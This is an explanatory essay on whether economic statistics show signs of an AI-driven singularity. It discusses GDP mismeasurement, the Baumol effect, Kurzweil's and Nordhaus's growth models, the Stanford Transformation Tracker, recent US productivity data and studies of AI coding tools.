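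Any such comparison must also include the uncounted benefits of earlier inventions. Robert Gordon argues that these were far larger than the benefits of information technology. Nordhaus agrees, citing inventions such as indoor plumbing, anaesthetics, antibiotics and electricity. If Gordon is right, adding all these benefits to GDP would show a larger slowdown in growth since the middle of the twentieth century. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody ran such surveys in 1900, but most people would probably give up social media before plumbing.

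Nordhaus also sees a basic problem with adding up total benefits. To calculate what water is worth, for example, one has to choose a starting point. Water is worth as much as life itself if the starting point is no water at all, but the answer is completely different if it is the amount people used in 1700. With several necessities, the total could be infinite several times over. Market prices avoid this problem because they measure the value of having a little more or less of a good.

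GDP is a poor measure of how much technology improves people's lives. Americans aged 15 and over spend only about a quarter of their waking hours at work, and technology may have improved the rest of their time more than their work. But the feedback in Roodman's model requires output that people can invest in machines, skills and research, and they cannot invest the enjoyment they get from free videos.

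Poor measurement could also hide only a limited amount of growth. If output grew by 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold, while official figures showed 3%, actual output would be more than twice the official figure after five years.

### Measuring AI

None of these studies covers the recent growth in AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) examines how AI appears in the national accounts. AI is spread across software, computing equipment and data, and has no category of its own.

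Economic data can understate how much AI is used outside the technology sector, because firms increasingly rent it through cloud services. If a bank buys servers and software, statisticians count the purchase as investment, but if it pays a monthly subscription for the same computing power, they count the payment as a running cost, like electricity. The cloud company's servers still count as investment, but the profits from them appear in the technology sector.

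The other difficulty is that no official price index measures how fast AI is getting cheaper for a given quality. For instance, if the price of a query falls by 20% in a year while the usefulness of the answers rises by 30%, the price for the same quality has fallen by 38%. Statisticians who followed only the price of a query would miss almost half of that decline. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial quality-adjusted index, and its decline alone would suggest that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms respond to lower prices are more cautious. Many firms have not yet reorganized their work around AI, and AI may speed up tasks that were not holding production back.

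This understatement could grow because people are buying more AI. If consumers' spending on AI reached 1% of GDP and the price index missed 40 percentage points of AI's annual price decline, official figures would understate GDP growth by about 0.4 points a year. Those figures would already include much of what firms gain from AI, because they count those firms' output. Official data also include part of the progress in software. In related work, the same economists attribute about half of American labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software.

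Firms' spending on reorganization may cause a larger but temporary error. When a firm retrains its staff and redesigns its procedures for a new technology, it uses labour that could have produced something for sale. If statisticians don't count the result as investment, productivity seems to fall. Later the firm produces more using this uncounted capital, and productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting such investments related to computers and software would put American TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

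If that whole gap had opened after 2004, it would amount to 1.1 percentage points of growth a year, which is most of the slowdown in TFP. But firms were already reorganizing around computers in the 1990s, and the intangible investments that Byrne and colleagues counted added more to labour productivity growth before 2004 than after. With AI, the same effect could hide some growth in the first years of adoption, but official figures would later overstate growth as the investments paid off.

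## Why can rapid change seen close up mislead about the whole economy?

Correcting measurement errors would not turn the slow growth of recent decades into an acceleration, yet many people who work with new technology are sure that they are seeing one. They may be right about what they see, since the executives who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun mostly run technology firms, where change really is fast. Their mistake, if they are making one, is to infer from those firms that the whole economy is accelerating.

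### The fastest sectors tend to shrink

Suppose a sector accounts for 2% of all spending and raises its productivity by 10% a year, while the rest of the economy stands still. By Hulten's rule, it initially adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. As the sector becomes more productive, the price of its product falls relative to other prices, and its share of spending then depends on how much more of the product people buy.

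The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price raises the relative quantity by only about 5%, so people spend less on the product than before. In general,

sector's spending / all other spending = (2/98) × (relative price)^(1 − elasticity)

The table applies this formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and continuous compounding:

| Years | Relative price | Share of spending | Contribution to growth (points) |
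|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 37% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 |

Someone who spent thirty years in this sector would see output per worker rise twentyfold with no sign of slowing. But over the same period, the sector's contribution to national growth would fall by three-quarters. Even if the sector kept improving forever, it would raise total output by only about 4%.

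Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s by focusing on the sectors that improve slowly. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' wages have to rise roughly in line with wages elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending and jobs shift towards the activities that improve least. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, largely because farmers became so productive.

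The sector's share stays constant when the elasticity is exactly one and rises when it is above one, in which case a small sector can eventually dominate growth.

### Why exponential curves seem to bend at the present

A second error comes from looking at graphs. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described exponential growth as almost unnoticed until it reaches the "knee of the curve" and then explodes. In a blog post, *Singularity is near*, amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent knee moves when someone redraws the curve at a different scale, and it always appears near the right-hand edge.

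Consider a quantity that grows by 2% a year, with its last 200 years plotted on a square graph with an ordinary vertical axis. The curve starts out nearly flat and then seems to bend upward, reaching a slope of 45 degrees about 69 years before the end. This bend falls around 1831 on a graph that ends in 1900 and around 1931 on one that ends in 2000. The two graphs are identical except for the labels on their axes. A viewer of either would conclude that growth had recently taken off, although the growth rate never changed.

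The writer Kevin Kelly also argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, that the moment when exponential growth seems to shoot towards infinity is always "just about now".

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but argued that growth still becomes explosive once it reaches a level that matters to society. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, but growth at the same rate from 10 million to 80 million changed many people's lives.

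This is a fair reply, but it replaces the claim that the curve has a knee with a different claim. The number of computers at which the internet begins to matter depends on how people use it, and nobody can read that number off the curve. Reaching that number also doesn't imply faster GDP growth.

Kurzweil was also right that a close view can mislead in the opposite direction. Over ten years, 2% growth raises output by 22%, close to the 20% from adding a fixed 2% of the initial output each year. Over a century, 2% growth multiplies output by about 7, while the fixed additions only triple it. People who extend the recent past in a straight line will underestimate even ordinary exponential growth.

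### Kurzweil's law and his lists of milestones

The objection about knees applies only to growth at a constant rate, but Kurzweil claims that progress itself speeds up. His law of accelerating returns says that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, provides better tools for the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then reaching a plateau. A new technology takes over before the old one levels off for good. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain that Kurzweil sees these S-curves as adding up to an overall exponential trend. His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits.

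In 2001 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. He expected the twenty-first century to see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace, compared with about 25 for the whole twentieth century.

His best data show much slower acceleration. He found that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Growth did accelerate, but in the formula he fitted to these data, the growth rate takes about 57 years to double, not ten. The formula also covers only computing, where progress has been unusually fast, and not the whole economy.

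Kurzweil's case for a general acceleration rests more on milestones. *Countdown to Singularity*, a chart in his book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Events millions of years ago were millions of years apart, while recent ones are years or decades apart.

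Such a line can appear even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but people remember fewer of the older ones, so that an event from 1,000 years ago is a tenth as likely to make the list as one from 100 years ago. The list would then contain about as many events from each tenfold stretch of time. With five events in each stretch, the typical gaps would be:

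| Time before the present | Years covered | Average gap between listed events |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 years | 9,000 | 1,800 years |
| 100–1,000 years | 900 | 180 years |
| 10–100 years | 90 | 18 years |

Events seem to come 100 times as often in the last row as in the first only because of what people remember. The choice of categories can also make events seem more frequent in recent times. Kurzweil's examples of technological steps include fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. Fire stands for a huge number of discoveries about cooking, heating and toolmaking, most of which left no record, while recent discoveries of similar size each have a name and a date.

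The acceleration in the chart may still be real. Technology clearly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but a list of remembered events can't show how much faster, or whether the pace is still rising.

Kelly also objected that the chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic axis, which never reaches zero, so its line always heads for a singularity at the date it is drawn. He noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years short of the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening already, according to the reprint of Kelly's essay in Veneer Magazine.

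Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid", because nobody can extend a straight line along a logarithmic time axis. He wrote that the chart was meant only to show that acceleration had occurred. A forecast would need an ordinary time axis. That answers Drum, but it also means that the line's straightness is no evidence for the singularity Kurzweil expects in the 2040s. Kurzweil also rejected the idea of infinite growth, and compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see beyond.

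The historian Michael Bess instead takes the numbers literally in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books. He starts from Kurzweil's statement that the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into 20 years at the pace of 2000. The next such step would take 14 years, the one after that seven, and so on. Bess thinks this soon becomes absurd. If every further step took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's repeated doublings must therefore either turn into the hyperbolic growth he disclaims or slow down at some point that can't be determined from the milestones.

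In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly coal output was doubling. Fisher and Severini recount that he later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also applied his law to the economy, where it can be checked. He noted that American labour productivity had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that, with growth reaching an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He concluded that productivity was entering the steep part of the curve. These figures came from the middle of the surge that ended around 2004.

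He also forecast that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every decade, and that recessions would be "shallow and short lived". He said policymakers considered 3.5% growth safe. If growth had started at that rate in 2001 and followed his forecast, it would have reached 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021, and output would have grown to about four and a half times its 2001 level. Instead, output rose by about half. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years.

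In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have made America's expected debts look trivial. A fivefold increase would have required growth of 8.4% a year. Total real GDP grew by about 2.1% a year over roughly that period, or about 50% in 20 years, and output per person grew by less.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes him as valuing the time Americans spent on social media in 2019 at more than $1 trillion. That was about 5% of GDP. If this benefit had grown from nothing over 15 years, adding all of it to GDP would have raised growth by about a third of a percentage point a year. His estimate therefore explains only a small part of the gap between his forecast and the official figures.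 By 2021, closing that gap would have required more than ten percentage points of extra growth a year.

### More code but few more releases

Even within a fast-moving industry, activity can grow much faster than the output that reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing code and working on it together. They looked at three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; synchronous agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and asynchronous agents, which take on a whole task and return the finished work for review.

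The economists used Microsoft's records and traces left in public code to find out when each developer first used an AI tool. They then paired that developer with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. They avoided comparing developers in the same year because many in the comparison group might have been using AI privately. Both developers in a pair had to be active on the date of comparison, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. As a check, the economists ran the same comparison for two products that don't use AI and found much smaller effects.

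The table shows the combined effect of adopting the tools. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
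| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, explains that the researchers did not estimate an effect of asynchronous agents on releases, because these agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

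Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75·A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The economists fitted the model's constants to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The constants imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, to 3.28 times the original amount. Applying the formula five times gives 30% more commits and 9% more releases, compared with actual increases of 36% and 10%. This isn't an independent test, since the constants were chosen to match these results. The model implies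 that releases would rise by less than 10% even if writing code took no time. In practice, developers could spend the time they save on later stages, which would make the gain larger.

The link from releases to use looks even weaker. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Downloads of new apps were also flat on Google's store, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

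Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, though they can't tell whether the apps are poor or people need time to find them. This conclusion may be a little too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could raise productivity without appearing in an app store.

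Other measures of AI's role in coding differ just as widely. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in American code on GitHub. In the abstract of their published data set, they put the resulting increase in code contributions at 3.6%. Much of what AI writes may replace code that people would have written anyway.

Even the people doing the work can misjudge its speed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Becker and others in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower, though the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may well save developers time, but their impressions would be weak evidence of how much.

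### The automation debate of the 1960s

Americans had a similar argument about computers sixty years ago. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group expected it to create almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour. They thought jobs could then no longer provide most people with an income, so they proposed that the government guarantee one. They also argued that productivity growth had already risen as automation spread.

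That last claim had some support. A national commission on automation reported in 1966 that output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since the war, up from about 2% in the preceding decades. But much of the increase came from farming, which was mechanizing quickly and losing workers. Outside farming, the commission put growth at about 2.5% a year, compared with 2% before.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, was even more optimistic about the machines. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do "any work a man can do". Yet he didn't expect the economic upheaval the memorandum described. In 1966 he wrote that the world's economic problems for the next generation would be problems of scarcity, "not of intolerable abundance". He argued that people would still find work in whatever they did relatively well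 compared with machines.

Work did not vanish in the boom that followed, and unemployment stayed below 4% from 1966 to 1969. Productivity growth then slowed. Output per hour outside farming had grown by about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973, but labour productivity growth averaged only 1.56% a year between 1974 and 1995. The twenty years in Simon's forecast ended during this slowdown. He was wrong about how soon machines could do all human work, but largely right that the economy would not be transformed in the meantime.

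The memorandum described real automation. Machines took over many tasks in factories and offices, and computers later contributed to a productivity surge. But the surge came three decades after the memorandum, which had led people to expect a much larger one. Electric motors took about four decades to contribute to a productivity surge. In both cases, people who saw the technology early were right that it was important to particular kinds of work, but could have been wrong by decades about when it would matter for national growth.

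The same could be true of AI. Demirer and colleagues found that agents raised the number of pull requests by much more than their model predicted from faster coding alone, probably because the agents also help with later stages. The stage at which a tool helps matters a lot. With the constants they estimated, doubling the lines of code would raise releases by about 8%, while doubling pull requests would raise them by about 25%. If AI also took over reviewing and releasing software, most of the old bottleneck would disappear. Developers who expect rapid change because they now see code appear faster than anyone can check it may therefore be right, but early. Even then, the gain would be in software, and other industries have their own bottlenecks.

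## Do the signs of an approaching singularity appear in the national accounts?

Bottlenecks slow growth less when machines can easily replace whatever is still scarce. Nordhaus focused on this substitution in his 2015 paper on the singularity. He used a simple growth model to work out which official statistics should change as a singularity approaches, then checked whether they were changing in the United States.

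### Nordhaus's model

The model has two inputs. Information capital, such as computers and software, improves every year, and firms can use part of their output to build more of it. Labour, which stands for all other inputs in the model, grows slowly or not at all. Output growth is a weighted average:

growth of output = α·(h + growth of capital) + (1 − α)·growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income and h is the rate at which capital improves. Growth speeds up if α rises, because the fast-growing input then gets more weight. Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

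If the elasticity is below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero as computers get better and cheaper. Output growth then falls to the growth rate of labour, because the scarce input holds everything back. If the elasticity is exactly one, the share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate:

growth of output = growth of labour + h·α/(1 − α)

With a constant workforce, a capital share of one-third and 10% yearly improvement, that rate is 5%.

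If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises towards 100%. Machines then produce nearly all the output, part of which pays for more and better machines. Growth approaches

growth of output = h + s·(output/capital) − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Output per unit of capital itself grows at the rate h, so with h at 10% the middle term doubles about every seven years. The growth rate therefore has no upper limit. But output stays finite at every date, unlike in hyperbolic growth.

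Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Growth exceeds 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes about 80%.

The table shows how gradual the approach is. It comes from solving his equations with a starting capital share of one-third, initial growth of 5% and depreciation of 5% a year:

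| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 40 | 66% | 15% | 12% |
| 60 | 86% | 34% | 27% |

In this model, wages rise quickly even as labour's share of income falls toward zero, because output is growing extremely fast. The growth rate of wages equals the growth rate of output divided by the elasticity, or 80% of output growth.

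The model starts with growth of 5%, well above the American average, because it treats all capital as if it improved as fast as computers. It also leaves out the feedback central to Good's argument. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post, points out that the rate of innovation in the simulation never changes, so growth accelerates only because firms replace labour with capital. If richer societies also invented faster, growth would rise sooner.

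### The seven tests of 2015

Nordhaus derived one test from what people buy and six from how firms produce. The table gives his data for the United States. Where it lists three growth rates, they cover 1960–1990, 1990–2000, and 2000 to 2012 or 2013.

| What should happen before a singularity | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products that are getting cheaper | It shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
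| TFP growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They got cheaper by 1.4%, 1.5% and 0.5% a year | Negative |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year | Negative |
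| Information capital makes up more of the capital stock | Its share rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | They grew by 1.8%, 2.0% and 1.1% a year | Negative |

The spending test concerns the Baumol effect, explained in the previous section. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for dozens of consumption categories since 1929. Over the whole period, when one category's relative price rose 10% more than another's, spending on it typically grew about 4% more. This shift towards products that were becoming relatively more expensive lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year in the industries with the best data, and by much less if he left out petrol. Even a positive result would not have pointed to unlimited growth, because if people spent all their money on the fastest-improving product, total consumption could grow only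 as fast as that product improved.

The positive result for capital's share is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus counted all income other than workers' pay as capital income, including rent on housing and the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly pay for their work. He could not explain why the share had risen, so the rise may be unrelated to computers. If the share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

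Information capital is even further from dominating. The 10.1% in the table combines information-processing equipment with software, research and other intellectual property. Computers fell from 0.7% of the capital stock in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, and most of the increase in the combined share came from software and research. If that share kept growing at its average rate since 1960, about 1.5% a year, it would take nearly 140 years to reach 80%. This estimate is very rough, because the 80% in the simulation is capital's share of income, not information capital's share of the capital stock.

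The negative results for capital prices and wages are informative because both should change well before growth reaches 20%. In the simulation, wage growth triples in the first 40 years. Actual wage growth was slower after 2000 than in either earlier period.

### What Nordhaus changed

Nordhaus revised the paper in January 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021. The revision already contained the final six tests. He dropped capital prices and wages as separate tests and took the test of consumer spending off the main list. In their place he added the elasticity of substitution and a check for mismeasurement, and the results still did not suggest that the singularity was near.

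The check for mismeasurement was negative, for reasons covered in the section on GDP. The test of the elasticity of substitution matters more, since the whole model depends on that elasticity, and Nordhaus rated its result ambiguous. From earlier studies and recent data, he concluded that the elasticity between labour and all capital is close to one and that nobody can reliably say whether it is above or below one. Information capital seems to replace other inputs more easily, with an elasticity above one, but the estimate for equipment may have fallen below one since 2000.

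Even small differences above one matter a great deal. In the model,

capital income / labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity and effective capital is the amount of capital adjusted for its quality. For capital's share to rise from one-third to 80%, the ratio on the left has to rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. If σ is 2, effective capital per worker has to rise 64-fold. If σ is 1.25, it has to rise about 33,000-fold, and if σ is 1.1, more than 8 billion-fold. Estimates that can't tell 0.9 from 1.1 therefore can't tell an economy whose growth is fading from one that will explode after a very long time.

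Past estimates of the elasticity may also be a poor guide to future technology. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes labour from the job. Steam engines and electricity made human work more productive, whereas a superintelligent machine would replace it. The elasticity could rise once machines can do the last part of a job that still needs a person.

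### The Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped his tests would become a running scoreboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by Erik Brynjolfsson, now publishes one called the Transformation Tracker. The lab's page *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes the tracker's twelve indicators and rates each one every month.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It left out the elasticity and mismeasurement because nobody publishes regular, consistent estimates of them. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it was unsure which way the ratio would move. The ratio might rise at first, if capital piled up before it raised output much, but would eventually fall as each unit of capital produced more and more. Nordhaus's equations partly support this objection. Once capital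 earns nearly all income, output is proportional to quality-adjusted capital, and the ratio between them stops rising.

The lab added indicators including electricity generation, real interest rates and a measure of how close production is to running without people. The last measure tracks where the money spent on a product goes. If someone spends $100 on a computer, part of it pays the manufacturer's workers, part goes to the factory's owners, and the rest buys parts from suppliers, who divide their revenue the same way. The lab follows the money down the whole supply chain and adds up what capital receives. If that total reached $100 for electronics, machines would be making machines without any labour. The lab finds that capital's share is flat or falling slightly.

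The rule for rating an indicator has five steps:

1. The lab arranges each series so that an increase points towards transformation. It converts percentage shares to a scale without upper or lower limits.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the series tends to stray from the trend and for how long.
3. It simulates many artificial histories with the same trend and the same kind of fluctuations, then fits a new trend to each. This shows how uncertain the original trend is.
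4. From each artificial history, it simulates the years after 2019 as if the series had stayed at its 2010 trend level, apart from the usual fluctuations.
5. It compares the average of the actual data over a year with the simulated values. An indicator above 95% of them counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80% and 95% marks counts as mild evidence. The lowest fifth counts as contradictory evidence, and everything else is neutral.

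On 1 July 2026 the ratings were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of TFP; growth of labour productivity; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth of energy consumption |
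| Contradictory | None |

*AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports "no decisive evidence of transformation". As of May, the lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. It had moved real interest rates from neutral to mild since an earlier version of the tracker.

### Why an old trend can count as strong evidence

In the fourth step, the lab holds each series at its 2010 trend level instead of extending the trend, so a series that was already rising moves closer to the threshold for strong evidence even if its trend doesn't change. Suppose a share stood at 38% in 2010 and had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year, with fluctuations of about one point around the trend. On the same trend, it would reach 41% in 2020 and almost 43% in 2026. The threshold would be around 39.6%, ignoring uncertainty in the trend, so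 the share would have counted as strong evidence in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

If the lab had extended the trend to 2026 instead, the same share would fall exactly on the trend, and the rating would be neutral.

The lab made this choice deliberately. It wanted to count a long, persistent rise as evidence, since Nordhaus's model predicts one in capital's share. It also wanted a series that had been falling before 2019 to recover to a higher level before it could count in favour of transformation. Both aims are reasonable, but the resulting rule measures how far a series has risen since 2010, not whether anything has changed recently. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, which is compatible with a slow approach to a singularity but doesn't show that AI has caused a break.

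Chance would also produce some positive ratings. If all twelve series had no trend and moved independently, two or three would be expected to rate as mild or strong, and about as many as contradictory. In fact, six were rated mild or strong and none contradictory, which is a clear tilt towards positive ratings. But the indicators overlap, with software counted in two of them, and the old trends explain at least the two strong ratings. The three series that directly measure growth in output or productivity are all neutral.

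Official figures published since July show capital's share still rising. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), workers received 53.0% of output in the business sector outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47% for everything else. But at the pace Nordhaus used for his projection, that share would take another 70 years to reach 80%, close to his original date of 2100.

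### American growth in 2025 and 2026

American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months.

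Quarterly growth has been very uneven. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth. Anyone looking only at the second quarter of 2025 or the third of 2026 could have mistaken a good quarter for an acceleration.

The estimates also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% in November, mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. Software led the increase in investment, and most of that came from revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The higher growth rate therefore partly reflects a new estimate of software prices, which are especially hard to measure.

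Labour productivity is a better test than GDP, but its estimates have changed just as much. The figures below are for the nonfarm business sector, with quarterly growth at annual rates. They come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and press reports on it. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives the earlier figures for the two full years and the later one for the third quarter of 2025. Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3* gives the later figure for the fourth quarter, and the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives the later ones for the full years.

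| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025, full year | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | |

The figure for the third quarter of 2026 predates the large upward revision to GDP, so the next estimate will probably be higher. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to that quarter, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also reports. Parkiet puts growth over the same year at 2.3% for business output and 0.2% for hours worked.

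Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the gain of 0.7 percentage points is about half as large as the one after 1995, and the period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released. So far the faster growth has made output per hour about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, which a one-off improvement could explain as well as a lasting rise in the growth rate.

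### Did AI cause the productivity gains?

Brynjolfsson put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7% and saw it as a sign that AI was beginning to raise productivity. The Economist and others doubted that AI had contributed much to the growth.

The official average for 2025, after revision, is 2.3%, lower than Brynjolfsson's figure. Part of the difference may come from whether one compares yearly averages or fourth quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported growth of 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. It later cut the annualized rate for the last quarter by one percentage point, which would lower growth over the four quarters to about 2.5%.

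The timing is a bigger problem for the AI explanation than the size of the figure. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and by 2.3% in 2025, even though firms used more AI in 2025. Productivity growth varies for many reasons, so a single year's growth can't show whether AI had a large effect or none.

The Productivity Institute's more ordinary explanation for the gains in 2025 is that output grew strongly while firms added few hours of work amid uncertainty about policy. If a company gets more orders but hesitates to hire, its output per hour rises even if its technology hasn't changed. The institute says AI adoption is still limited, though it is rising among large firms and shows early signs of longer-term benefits.

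Slow hiring could itself be an effect of AI. The Stanford lab looks for this effect in payroll records from 25,000 firms, sorting occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 3.8% a year.

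These differences are too small to explain much of the growth in productivity. The most exposed occupations made up 38% of employment in the sample. If they had grown as fast as the least exposed ones, total employment would have grown about a third of a percentage point faster each year. So even if AI caused the whole difference, and firms produced just as much with fewer people, AI would have added only about that much to annual productivity growth. This calculation leaves out any gains from AI making the remaining workers faster.

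It also isn't clear that AI caused the difference. The lab's research note cites several studies with evidence against this. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern among young workers in Denmark, but it is no stronger in firms that encourage AI use. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale finds little relation between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States.

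### Building data centres and using them

Spending on data centres can raise GDP before it has any effect on productivity, though imports limit the rise. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in the United States, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $4 billion, the value of the work done in the country, such as construction. The builders' hours rise along with their output, so output per hour may hardly change.

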